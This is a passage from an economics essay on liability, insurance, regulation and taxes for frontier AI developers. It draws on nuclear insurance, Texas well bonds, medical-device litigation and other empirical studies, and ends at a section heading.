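The Future of Life Institute (2026) has also written a model product liability bill, which would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The institute complains that developers routinely use contracts to shift liability to deployers with little ability to test the model or make it safer. Such a contract does not stop an outsider from suing the developer, but it may let the developer recover the damages from the deployer. In theory, deployers would then pay less for a dangerous model, so the developer would still bear some of the cost.

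*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells several competing businesses access to its AI. In the initial version, only the businesses pay for accidents, and they negotiate with the developer over the price of access. The developer may still invest too little in safety because bargaining doesn't give it the full benefit of its investment. An extension that makes the developer liable gives similar results.

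In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for the developer or the businesses increases investment in safety, whereas in Laufer and colleagues' model a weak standard could make the product less safe. Tsoy attributes the difference to the latter model's simplified safety costs and lack of competition between businesses. Neither paper shows which assumptions fit real companies, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks.

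### When the developer cannot pay

Proving the case does not help the victim if the developer is judgment-proof, meaning it lacks the assets to pay the damages. The developer with $2 billion skips the tests because it expects to earn $200 million without them and only $180 million with them.

A low chance of losing in court has the same effect as low assets. The table combines the two, with profits in millions of dollars.

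| Developer's assets | Chance that victims win | Profit if untested | Profit if tested | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 100% | −200 | +100 | Test |
| $10 billion | 20% | +200 | +180 | Skip the tests |
| $4 billion | 100% | +100 | +160 | Test |
| $4 billion | 50% | +200 | +180 | Skip the tests |
| $2 billion | 100% | +200 | +180 | Skip the tests |

Liability has to be stronger to keep a harmful system off the market than to make its developer take precautions. The developer with only $150 million to gain will release its system after testing unless it expects to pay more than $5 billion if an accident happens. A developer with $4 billion in assets would therefore take the right precautions but still release a system that leaves society worse off.

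Even the largest developers may be unable to pay all the damages from a catastrophe. Much of a company's value depends on what investors expect it to earn, and a catastrophe could destroy that value just when victims needed the money. A company can also place a risky project in a subsidiary with few assets, since courts rarely make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts. A developer that expects the government to rescue it has even less reason to fear liability.

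Florida's suit names Sam Altman personally as well as OpenAI. Personal liability can make an executive more careful even if the company is judgment-proof, though no executive could pay for a $10 billion accident.

### Higher damages for ordinary accidents

If courts cannot make a company pay for an extreme accident, they could make it pay more for ordinary ones. Chen and Hua model this in a 2026 article in *The Economic Journal*, where AI can cause ordinary losses to third parties and also creates a risk of harm so large that full liability is impractical. In the model, a company that does not pay for the extreme risk will give AI too much autonomy. Raising damages for ordinary losses above the actual harm can correct this and leave society better off, even if it reduces research on safety.

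*Product Safety in the Age of AI*, an earlier version of Chen and Hua's article, uses self-driving vehicles as an example. Suppose a fleet causes $20 million a year in ordinary losses and another $80 million a year in expected harm from an extreme event, such as a faulty update that makes thousands of cars crash at once. The company would pay almost none of the $80 million. Fivefold damages for ordinary accidents would raise its expected payments from $20 million to $100 million, the total expected harm.

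Whether this also produces the right safety research depends on what the research achieves. The table compares two projects that cost $30 million each and shows their savings in millions of dollars.

| Project | Society saves | Company saves under ordinary damages | Company saves under fivefold damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve both risks | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Halve only the extreme risk | 40 | 0 | 0 |

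Fivefold damages lead the company to choose the first project, which Chen and Hua would call balanced research. Those damages give the company no reason to fund the second project, because that project doesn't prevent any of the accidents the company pays for. Raising the multiple would not help. Chen and Hua find that liability cannot achieve full efficiency when research targets extreme risk, and that regulations limiting that risk can do better. The regulator could require the second project if it knew that the project existed and would work.

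Hua (2024) adds in a seminar summary, *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, that the best damages for AI and for human users differ even when the losses are identical. A court that set the same damages for a crash whether AI or a person was driving would therefore miss the best outcome. The case for higher damages resembles Weil's argument for punitive damages and has the same weakness if a company can reduce small accidents without reducing large ones.

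### Premiums as a tax on risk

Compulsory insurance deals with low assets more directly. Suppose the state requires every developer in the example to insure against the full $10 billion, and insurers set premiums equal to the expected loss. The premium is $500 million for an untested release and $100 million for a tested one. The developer with $2 billion in assets therefore faces the same charges as under an accurate tax on risk, so it runs the tests.

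Unlike a tax, the premium pays for the compensation victims receive if they win. A private insurer also sets the premium and loses its own money if it sets it too low. The insurer would add a charge for administration and profit, so a few worthwhile releases would become unprofitable.

Even partial insurance can make testing the more profitable choice. If this developer had to buy $1 billion of insurance on top of its own $2 billion in assets, victims could collect $3 billion. The developer would then expect to earn $150 million without tests and $170 million with them.

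Insurance can also make a company less careful because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. If the premium were the same for tested and untested systems, it would work like a flat tax, and the developer would save money by skipping the tests. Insurers can require customers to pay the first part of any loss, known as a deductible. With a $1 billion deductible, running the tests would save the developer $40 million in expected losses. The insurer would still have to lower the premium by at least $60 million to make testing worthwhile.

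Insurers therefore have to observe what developers do. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), they can inspect a company, set safety conditions, refuse cover, and refuse to pay if the company has violated the policy. They may also fund safety research or lobby for stricter rules, since fewer accidents mean fewer claims. Insurance reduces harm only if these efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

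Trout expects insurance to help most where other pressures on companies are weak. It adds less when a product is faulty, because customers may already punish the maker. It is more promising for catastrophes that harm outsiders, because the company may be unable to pay for the damage and its managers may underestimate a danger they have never seen. Frontier AI companies are also racing for market share, and many of their founders are confident, so an insurer would have more bad decisions to correct.

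These conditions make improvement possible but do not ensure that insurers will achieve it. Competing insurers may underprice risk to win customers, or treat safety as a formality. If one insurer pays for research, its rivals may benefit without contributing. Trout would therefore require a few major developers to buy insurance that covers only catastrophes from a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by the companies it covers. Trout would forbid a developer from using a captive insurer that it alone owns, because the developer would then be supervising itself.

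An insurer might be no better than a regulator at telling a 1% risk from a 4.5% risk. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, expects insurers to model the steps that could lead to an accident, as they do for nuclear plants, because they would have too few past losses to rely on. Insurers also tend to charge more when a risk is uncertain. This gives developers a reason to provide evidence of safety, but it could keep a safe system off the market if the evidence is hard to produce. Trout's argument relies on theory and examples from other industries. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance but did not fund the research.

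### AI cover in 2026

Insurers have begun to limit their exposure to AI before any AI catastrophe has occurred. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought regulators' permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions.

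When an insurance policy excludes harm from AI, the company's own assets again become the main source of compensation. The exclusion may also lead a deployer to avoid a risky use, or to buy separate AI cover from an insurer that asks more questions. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and newer firms offer cover for chatbots and agents. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) predicted that cover for AI agents and cybersecurity would grow, while traditional markets such as car insurance might shrink.

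The available insurance appears small compared with catastrophic losses. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay only 3% of the loss in the worked example.

Insurers are particularly wary of losses that happen together. They can pay for one hospital's mistake out of the premiums from thousands, but not if all the hospitals use the same model and it fails everywhere at once. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) decides which companies should pay for accidents regardless of fault by asking what risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. Financial advice fails this test because a market crash can hurt every customer at the same time and no adviser can prevent it.

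### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst possible accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now runs until the end of 2065. The Act combines compulsory insurance with payments from the whole industry.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The reactor site's insurer | $500 million |
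| Second | All reactor operators, after an accident | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or nearly $16 billion in total |
| Any further harm | Congress decides whether and how to compensate victims | No fixed amount |

These figures include the January 2024 increase in the first layer and the latest inflation adjustment to the second, made in 2023. An operator pays at most about $25 million a year per reactor towards the second layer. Together, the two layers cap the industry's liability at roughly $16 billion. By comparison, Japan's government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident, including dismantling the plant, at more than ¥20 trillion (well over $100 billion).

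Under the act, the operator's insurance covers anyone legally responsible for the accident, including suppliers, so victims can collect without working out which company's part failed. If the government classes the accident as extraordinary, operators also give up several defences, and victims do not have to prove negligence.

Trout's 2024 paper proposes adapting this system to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Only frontier developers would be liable for these events. Claimants would not have to prove fault, but liability would be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance. Making only developers liable would avoid disputes between developers, deployers and users over who is liable. It would suit cases where the deployer, such as a hospital, cannot fix the model, but it would give careless deployers less reason to take precautions.

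A cap on liability can weaken deterrence less than it seems to. In the worked example, if liability were capped at $6 billion and insured, the developer that stood to gain $300 million would run the tests, and the one that stood to gain $150 million would stay off the market. The insured cap would deter a company with only $2 billion in assets better than unlimited liability would. Trout suggests that raising a cap far above about $200 billion would reduce activity without making developers more careful. But less activity is desirable if the remaining risk outweighs the benefits, and the public would bear any harm above the cap.

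The shared second layer affects incentives differently. Suppose five AI developers each promise $1.9 billion towards any accident, on top of the $500 million of insurance held by the developer that caused it, so victims of the $10 billion accident can collect everything. If one developer runs the tests, its own expected payments fall by only $96 million (4% of $2.4 billion), which is less than the tests cost, so it will skip them. The other four developers would together save $304 million if it ran the tests, so they have a strong reason to insist that it does.

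Nuclear operators police each other in this way. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Trout describes a case in which the institute, after its warnings went unheeded, took them to a utility's board and the federal regulator. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The operators' insurance mutual requires its members to join the institute. A mutual of AI developers could require similar inspections before it covered a new model.

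AI developers might cooperate less readily than nuclear utilities. They compete for the same customers around the world, whereas many utilities serve separate regions and can share safety information without losing business. An inspector from a rival developer could learn valuable secrets about a model. An insurance pool for AI developers would also be much smaller, with about five frontier labs in the United States instead of some 95 reactors. A flaw common to several models could lead to claims against most of the pool's members at once. The pool could not easily include a developer abroad or someone who modified published weights.

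Nuclear insurers also know which reactors exist and where they are, and the federal regulator licenses every one. An AI insurer would have to find out for itself what a developer was training and how many agents it was running, unless the law gave someone the power to require that information.

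## What past experience shows about deterrence and innovation

The best evidence on how rules, taxes and liability each work comes from other industries, where economists can compare companies affected by a change in the law with similar companies that were not.

### Bonds for Texas oil producers

The Price-Anderson Act covers about 95 reactors, but a Texas law passed in 2001 covered thousands of oil and gas producers. Producers must plug wells that have stopped producing, which may otherwise pollute the groundwater. Small companies could avoid this cost by going out of business and leaving "orphan" wells for the state to plug. The law required every producer to post a bond that the state could draw on if the producer failed to clean up. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers set the price of each bond based on the driller's safety record and its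 ability to pay for environmental damage.

Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose when the rule would apply to them. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could therefore compare companies that already had a bond with companies that did not yet need one. The table shows the percentage of established companies that left the industry in each March-to-February year.

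| Size of company | 2001 | 2002 (rule takes effect) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The small companies with the worst environmental records left, and most of their production moved to larger companies with better records. Departing companies left about 16 orphan wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. Boomhower also found that violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter and that blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) fell by 69%. These two figures are less certain because they compare Texas before and after the law passed, and something else could have changed at the same time. The estimated fall in blowouts is 51% with Louisiana as a comparison.

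A bond on an oil or gas well works only if it is large enough to get the well's eventual owner to plug it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-value wells tend to pass to low-value companies, and that transferred wells are less likely to be plugged.

The Texas study is good evidence for compulsory insurance where the problem is a company's lack of assets. It applies better to small AI companies than to frontier developers. About 60% of the Texas producers had revenue below $250,000 a year, and officials knew roughly what it cost to plug a well. A frontier developer has billions of dollars, and nobody knows what its worst accident would cost. Texas also became safer partly because its larger companies had better records. If the largest AI developers are no safer than their smaller rivals, driving out those rivals would not improve safety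 in the same way.

### Strict liability and the move to small firms

Strict liability without a guarantee may push dangerous work towards companies that cannot pay. The best evidence comes from American laws on hazardous waste. Between 1987 and 1995, the number of states that held polluters strictly liable for cleaning up contaminated sites rose from 27 to 40, while the others relied on negligence.

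Strict liability appears to reduce toxic spills, although it seemed at first to fail. *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin) found that states with strict liability had more spills than similar states, and continued to have more after adopting it. But states with serious spills were also more likely to adopt strict liability. After allowing for this, *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) found that strict liability appeared to make spills less serious. The published version (Alberini and Austin, 2002) found that it reduced both their frequency and their severity.

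The conclusion therefore depends on a statistical model of why states chose their laws. In *On and Off the Liability Bandwagon*, Alberini and Austin suggest several reasons, including the kind of pollution a state had, its resources and its reluctance to discourage business. If the model leaves out an important reason, the estimated benefit could be wrong.

In states with strict liability, smaller firms were associated with more spills, which suggests that they had specialised in riskier work, though their number had not necessarily grown. Alberini and Austin give an extreme example from before these laws. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to a small company run by two of its former employees. The company contaminated its plant and discharged Kepone into the James River. The federal environmental agency fined the company $3.8 million, but by then it was worth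 only $32.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argue that companies have a strong incentive to hand over hazardous work to others when the damages are large and appear only years later. They link changes in liability in the early 1970s to the entry of small corporations into risky industries. But stricter liability also changes costs and prices across an industry, and small firms may enter for that reason alone, so the link is weaker evidence than it seems.

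A 1998 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, provides a clearer test. Before it, some federal courts fairly readily made parent companies pay to clean up their subsidiaries' pollution, while others did so only in narrow circumstances. The Supreme Court applied the narrow standard nationwide. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2018) compared subsidiaries in regions where the decision newly protected parents with those in regions where parents were already protected.

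Over the next five years, the newly protected subsidiaries released nearly 10% more toxic pollution into the ground than the others. They did not produce more goods, but they made fewer changes to their processes to reduce pollution. The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances, and plants without a parent company showed no such effect. The main weakness of this evidence is that the plants reported their own emissions. Emissions are also only a rough guide to the harm people suffered.

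Some AI work could move the same way. A tiny contractor can't afford to train a frontier model, but a developer could put hazardous testing in a subsidiary or leave the riskiest agents to small deployers. An AI liability law would need to hold the parent company liable or require whichever company does the work to carry insurance.

### Liability for medical mistakes

Studies of medical malpractice disagree about how much the threat of damages improves safety. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) examined five American states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. Patient safety in their hospitals gradually got worse relative to hospitals in states without caps. But five states is a small sample, and the safety measures came from hospital records, which can miss errors or classify them differently.

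*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compares active-duty members of the American armed forces, who cannot sue over treatment in military hospitals, with their families, who are treated in the same hospitals and can sue. Spending on patients who could not sue was about 5% lower, with no measurable harm to their health. But service members are younger and fitter than most patients, so careless treatment may do them less visible harm.

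Both studies concern treatments that hospitals give thousands of times, so doctors and insurers can learn from past claims. The studies are a reasonable guide to routine harm from AI, such as bad medical advice, but not to a kind of accident that no developer has yet had to pay for.

### When liability discourages invention

Liability can discourage innovation, but it can also encourage it, because companies may invent safer products to avoid lawsuits. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) describes two studies that support this view. One found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs spent relatively more on research. The other, by Galasso and Luo, found that companies filed fewer patents for medical devices in states that reduced doctors' liability, presumably because the doctors had less need for safer tools. The first study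 shows only a correlation, and neither shows how many injuries the new products prevented.

Their study of medical implants shows when the opposite can happen. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, a much richer company that had supplied the polymer. Galasso and Luo found 485 such lawsuits. DuPont and other large suppliers responded by withdrawing from the implant market, including from products unrelated to jaws.

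Galasso and Luo analysed 46,645 American medical device patents with application dates from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants, where the lawsuits were concentrated, and compared other implants with devices that are not implanted. After 1990, patenting of implants was 36% lower than expected from this comparison. The average implant category had about one patent a year instead of the expected one and a half.

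Foreign implant makers, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers, were less affected. This suggests that the loss of materials, rather than patients' fear of implants, caused most of the fall. DuPont's patenting did not decline. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers that had no part in designing or making an implant, and implant patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but they do not subtract any benefit from fewer faulty implants.

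They expect the same could happen in AI. A frontier developer under joint and several liability would be in a position like DuPont's, and might refuse to serve hospitals or schools, where a lawsuit could cost far more than the sales bring in. The objection is weaker when developers are liable for faults in their own models, because a developer can change its model and restrict how people use it, whereas DuPont had no control over how Vitek designed a jaw implant.

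Lawsuits against device makers had a more limited effect. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020. According to a Cato Institute summary (2024), the data included 37 mass litigations against 16 firms, with 215,483 individual cases. During a mass litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, the companies sued were about 40% less likely to submit new products in the same category for approval. The decline did not spread to other categories, patenting did not slow, and product submissions recovered soon after the lawsuits ended.

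The devices that companies introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer, judging by reports of deaths and injuries. Companies being sued may have had other reasons to delay products, such as doubts about whether the underlying technology worked. Galasso and Luo therefore examined the effects of a 2008 Supreme Court decision that protected some devices from lawsuits, and the results confirmed the decline. The study covers only large companies, so it cannot show how many small companies never entered the market.

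For AI, how long a slowdown lasts matters more than how large it is. A seven-year slowdown would last longer than the time between GPT-3 and today's frontier models. It might also be harder to contain, because a developer that withdraws a general-purpose model withdraws it from every industry at once.

### Approval before sale or liability afterwards

Medical devices also provide the closest comparison between approval rules and liability. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes. Class III devices generally need approval based on clinical evidence, Class II devices usually need a lighter review, and most Class I devices need only a registered manufacturer. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared device types that the FDA moved to a lower class with similar types that it did not move.

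| Change | Innovation | New companies | Serious accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class III to II | Patents and applications to sell devices up 140–315% | Up 600% | No significant change |
| Class II to I | Modest increase in patents | Up 72% | Significant fall |

Rogers argues that accidents fell because the second change increased liability. A company that had passed FDA review could use this as a defence in court, but it lost the defence if its device moved to Class I. Safety improved mainly at larger firms, which could not escape damages through bankruptcy. Rogers found no detectable change in safety when the FDA deregulated more devices after courts had already removed the defence.

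This is good evidence that liability can replace some approval rules for familiar products, and it is also evidence against the safe harbour that Ball suggests for AI developers. But the FDA chose devices it already understood, such as soft contact lenses and ventilator tubing. Rogers found that deregulating a device before people knew how it could fail might increase the danger. Frontier models are closer to that kind of device. An AI tool that hospitals have used for years might suit a lighter rule, but a new model with unknown capabilities would not.

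### Charges on pollution

Taxes on pollution change behaviour. Sweden began to charge value-added tax on petrol in 1990 and introduced a carbon tax the next year. Andersson (2019), in *Carbon Taxes and CO₂ Emissions*, compared Sweden with a weighted average of other rich countries whose transport emissions had followed a similar path before these changes. Sweden's transport emissions were almost 11% lower than this comparison in an average year, and the carbon tax accounted for more than half of the difference. The estimate is limited because it covers only one country and depends on how well the weighted average shows what Sweden's emissions would have been without the taxes.

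A tax can also move pollution instead of preventing it. Alberini and Austin describe a 1997 study by Arik Levinson of state taxes on hazardous waste. States with high taxes seemed to attract more waste, because states that already received a lot of it had raised their taxes to discourage it. Once Levinson corrected for this, he found that higher taxes reduced the amount arriving from elsewhere, but that waste may have gone to another state.

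Rules can have a similar side effect. In a 1998 study that Alberini and Austin discuss, Hilary Sigman found more illegal dumping of used oil in states that required recycling. Those states may have passed their laws because they already had a dumping problem, so it is hard to tell whether the laws increased dumping.

The Swedish tax was easy to set because burning a litre of petrol always releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide. There is no comparable measure of the danger of an AI model. The study is therefore evidence that companies would respond to a tax on risk, but not that officials could calculate one. It is more relevant to a tax on tokens or computing power, although a developer can move its computing abroad far more easily than a Swedish driver can buy petrol in another country.

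### What the British sandbox achieved

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), the favourable study of Britain's financial sandbox, measured how well companies did, not how safe their products were. It followed 56 young financial technology companies that entered the sandbox between 2016 and 2019. Because they entered in five groups, the study could compare companies already inside with those that would enter later.

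After entering the sandbox, a company raised 15% more capital over two years, or about $700,000. Its chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose from about 6% to 9%. By 2022, 75% of the companies in the sandbox were still operating, compared with 60% of similar companies outside it. The benefits were greatest for small, young companies and for those seeking money from foreign or first-time investors, which suggests that the regulator's supervision reassured investors who knew little about the companies.

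The regulator chose 118 of 375 applicants, partly because it thought their products would benefit consumers, so some of the companies might have done well anyway. It did not publish the names of those it rejected. Cornelli and colleagues also say that it was too early to measure the effect on consumers. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) reports benefits beyond the companies that took part, but this result is still about the industry's growth.

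To show that an AI sandbox prevents harm, a study would need to count outcomes such as customer losses, complaints, and products that companies fixed or abandoned because of the trial. The British results give almost no support for using limited release to control frontier models, whose developers already have investors.

### Few developers and few accidents

Even good records may not settle these questions for frontier AI. The Texas study covered thousands of companies, while the United States has about five frontier labs. If one lab changes its policy after a new law, it may be responding to the law, to a rival or to an embarrassing accident.

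Counting incidents instead of companies helps, but only if there are enough incidents. Suppose a regulator compares the year before a law with the year after. If incidents are independent and companies report all of them, the regulator would need about 220 in the first year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% fall, the size of the fall in Texas water violations. It would need about 46 to have the same chance of detecting a 50% fall. With about 80 incidents in the first year, the number in California's complaint against OpenAI, it could reliably detect only falls of about 40% or more.

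AI also changes so quickly that comparing incidents before and after a law takes effect can be misleading. Incidents could double because companies are running four times as many agents, even though the rate per agent has halved. They could also fall because a new model replaced one that made more mistakes, for reasons unrelated to the law. Researchers had years to observe the same kinds of wells and implants, but a frontier model may be on the market for only a few months.

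None of the studies tests whether a law prevents a catastrophe that has never happened. For such risks, the best available measures are whether the law changes companies' precautions, such as how well they isolate their tests, and whether near misses become rarer.

### What to record now

Lawmakers can make later comparisons much easier by collecting the same data from every company, starting before new duties take effect.

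| Data | What to record | Question it would help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents and near misses | Date, model, severity, cause and amount of use | Does harm per use fall after a law starts? |
| Insurance | Premiums, limits, deductibles, exclusions and safety conditions | Do safer companies pay less? |
| Claims | Defendant, outcome, payment and time taken, including settlements | Do victims collect, and from whom? |
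| Safety work | Spending, staff, tests run and problems found | Do companies take more care? |
| Releases | Planned and actual dates, and products withdrawn or cancelled | Does the law delay useful products? |
| Company structure | Subsidiaries, contractors and their assets | Does risky work move to firms that cannot pay? |

Settlement terms are usually secret. A law could require insurers and companies to report them confidentially to a regulator, which could publish the totals.

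Publishing incident reports may change how liability works. For two decades, the FDA kept some reports about 100 categories of device in an undisclosed database. Galasso and Luo used this to show that public information about accidents affects how likely lawsuits are. If a state introduces public reporting and stricter liability together, researchers will struggle to tell which one made companies more careful. Recording when each report became public would help separate their effects.

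A rule that starts at different times for different companies can provide a comparison, if the companies do not choose their dates. A state that wanted hospitals or employers to insure their AI systems could copy Texas and apply the rule at each organisation's next licence renewal. For a year, it could compare the organisations that had insurance with those whose renewal had not yet come up. The European Union's new product liability rules are less useful for this, because a company can avoid them by launching a risky product before the start date.

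New York's law on frontier models gives developers much less time than California's to report most incidents. From January 2027, officials could compare reports of the same incidents under both laws to see whether the shorter deadline brings useful warnings sooner or just less complete information. The laws start a year apart, but both bind the same large developers, so comparing them cannot show how a developer would behave without any law.

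Regulators could also introduce chance deliberately. An agency with too few inspectors to audit every model in detail could choose models by lottery. If the audits regularly found serious problems that companies had not reported, the agency would know that the incident figures were too low. When a sandbox has more suitable applicants than places, the regulator could also choose by lottery, then record the harm caused by both winners' and losers' products.

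## Using the instruments together

Most of the evidence is about one instrument at a time, but companies usually face several at once. An American drug maker must test a new drug before the Food and Drug Administration will approve it, and patients can still sue if the drug harms them. Economists long treated rules and liability as alternatives and recommended whichever cost less to run. In the 1980s they began to explain why a state might want both.

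### When a second instrument adds something

Suppose the developer in the worked example could pay the full $10 billion and victims were certain to sue and win. Liability alone would make it run the tests, so a testing mandate would be redundant. Weil extends this point to regulation in general, arguing that developers who expect to pay for harm would probably do what any rule clearly worth its cost would require, even without the rule. The argument fails for the developer with only $2 billion, which skips the tests unless a rule requires them.

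In Shavell's model of firms that differ in how much harm they could do, combining regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone. The regulator sets a minimum level of precaution. The safer firms take only that minimum, while the threat of damages leads the more dangerous firms to take more.

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects that this result depends on courts repeatedly making the same mistake. Shavell assumes that courts award only the victim's loss, even though some injurers escape liability. If courts raised damages to compensate for this, and all firms had the same assets, the state would never need both instruments. It would use a rule alone if the firms were poor and liability alone if they were rich. Schmitz shows that the combination can still be best when some firms are rich and others are poor.

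Suppose each firm will cause an accident unless it takes precautions. The harm could be anything up to $100 million, with every amount equally likely, and only the firm knows how much it would be. Preventing the accident with probability x costs $50 million times x², so a 50% chance of preventing it costs $12.5 million. Half the firms have assets of $10 million and half have $100 million. The table shows the average cost of precautions and remaining harm per firm.

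| Policy | Average cost per firm |
|---|---|
| Liability alone | $39.4 million |
| Rule alone, requiring a 50% chance of prevention | $37.5 million |
| Liability and the same rule | $36.5 million |
| Liability and a rule requiring 41% | $36.2 million |
| Every firm takes ideal precautions | $33.3 million |

The best rule is less strict when the state also uses liability. Poor firms do only what the rule requires, but liability already gives rich firms good reason to take care, and a strict rule makes some of them spend too much on precautions. If every firm had the same assets, a rule alone would be better than liability alone when those assets were below about $37 million, and worse when they were above it.

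AI companies also range from very rich developers to start-ups with almost no assets. Schmitz notes that if rules could depend on a firm's assets, the state could regulate poor firms and leave rich ones to liability. The California and New York laws on frontier models do roughly the opposite, since their main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. The best defence of this approach is that the largest developers build the most dangerous models, and even they could not pay for the worst accidents.

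### Closing the remaining gap with a tax

A rule and liability together can still leave a harmful system on the market. Take the developer that stands to gain only $150 million, and suppose the company is worth $2 billion. A mandate makes it run the tests, which cost $100 million and still leave a 1% chance of $10 billion in harm. Because the developer can lose at most $2 billion in court, liability adds only $20 million to its expected costs. It releases the system for an expected profit of $30 million, even though the expected net loss to society is $50 million.

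The state could tax the harm that the developer could not pay for. A 1% chance of $8 billion in uncovered harm is an expected harm of $80 million. The table shows expected profits, in millions of dollars, as the instruments are added one at a time. It also includes another developer, which has the same assets but would gain $300 million.

| Law | Gain of 150: untested | Gain of 150: tested | Gain of 300: untested | Gain of 300: tested |
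|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | +50 | +30 | +200 | +180 |
| Liability and mandate | forbidden | +30 | forbidden | +180 |
| Liability, mandate and $80 million tax | forbidden | −50 | forbidden | +100 |
| Society's gain | −350 | −50 | −200 | +100 |

With all three instruments, the developer that stands to gain $150 million would expect to lose $50 million by releasing its system, so it does not. The other developer releases its system after testing. Both decisions are best for society.

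The mandate also makes the tax easier to design, because officials need to estimate only the risk that remains after testing. Without the mandate, if the state charged $80 million for every release, the developer with $300 million to gain would earn $120 million without tests and $100 million with them, so it would skip them. A tax that rose to $400 million for an untested release would prevent this and make the mandate redundant, but officials would then have to estimate the risk both with and without testing.

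Taxing only the uncovered harm also removes a reason to move risky work into a subsidiary with few assets. Moving the work to a subsidiary with $500 million would cut expected damages from $20 million to $5 million but raise the tax from $80 million to $95 million, so the total would still be $100 million. Compulsory insurance for the uncovered harm would have much the same effect.

### When nobody knows what counts as reasonable care

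A rule can also help when developers do not know what care a court will expect. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, analyse this problem under negligence. A working paper from 1987 sets out the mathematics. The firm chooses its level of care, x, to minimise

C(x) + R(x)A(x)

If a firm takes care x, C(x) is the cost of that care, A(x) is the expected harm, and R(x) is the chance that a court would later decide that x was not enough. More care reduces the harm, but the firm counts that benefit only to the extent that it expects to be held liable, so it may take too little care. More care also reduces R(x), which saves the firm money without further benefit to society, so it may take too much. Kolstad and colleagues prove that firms take too little care if the legal standard is uncertain enough, and too much if it is only slightly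 uncertain. Their example of high uncertainty is genetic engineering, which was a new technology at the time, and their example of low uncertainty is car accidents.

Suppose a developer that could pay $10 billion in damages is considering the tests and the $30 million safeguard that would halve the remaining risk. It thinks there is a 50% chance that a court would require neither, a 25% chance that it would require only the tests, and a 25% chance that it would require both. The tests alone cost $100 million and leave $25 million in expected damages, for a total of $125 million. Adding the safeguard would eliminate those damages but raise the total to $130 million, so the developer runs only the tests.

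Now suppose the state mandates the tests. The developer knows that no court will ask for less, so it estimates a 50% chance that a court would also require the safeguard. Its expected damages without the safeguard rise to $50 million, so it adds the safeguard. This is the best outcome for society, because the safeguard costs $30 million and prevents $50 million of expected harm.

The rule therefore produced the right amount of care even though it required less. Kolstad and colleagues prove that a rule used alongside negligence should normally require less than the best level of care, because requiring that level would lead firms to exceed it. If firms are already too careful, any rule that affects them makes them even more so. Suppose the safeguard cost $60 million, more than the harm it would prevent, and the developer put the chance that a court would require it at 35%. The mandate would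 raise that chance to 70%, and the developer would spend $60 million on the safeguard to avoid $70 million in expected damages.

These results depend on how a rule changes a firm's beliefs about the courts. Schmitz also points out that a well-chosen rule would achieve the best outcome in this model without liability. The model therefore explains why a state might add a rule to its negligence law, but not why it would still need negligence law if the rule were good. It would need it because, as Shavell notes, a regulator cannot tailor its rules to every firm.

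American courts have decided few AI cases, so a minimum standard is more likely to help now than after judges have settled what they expect. Rules are also more useful where the harm is death or serious injury, because money only partly compensates victims. D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019), in *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation*, find that when compensation is partial, negligence alone is inefficient if potential victims can also affect their own exposure to the risk.

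### What a rule means in court

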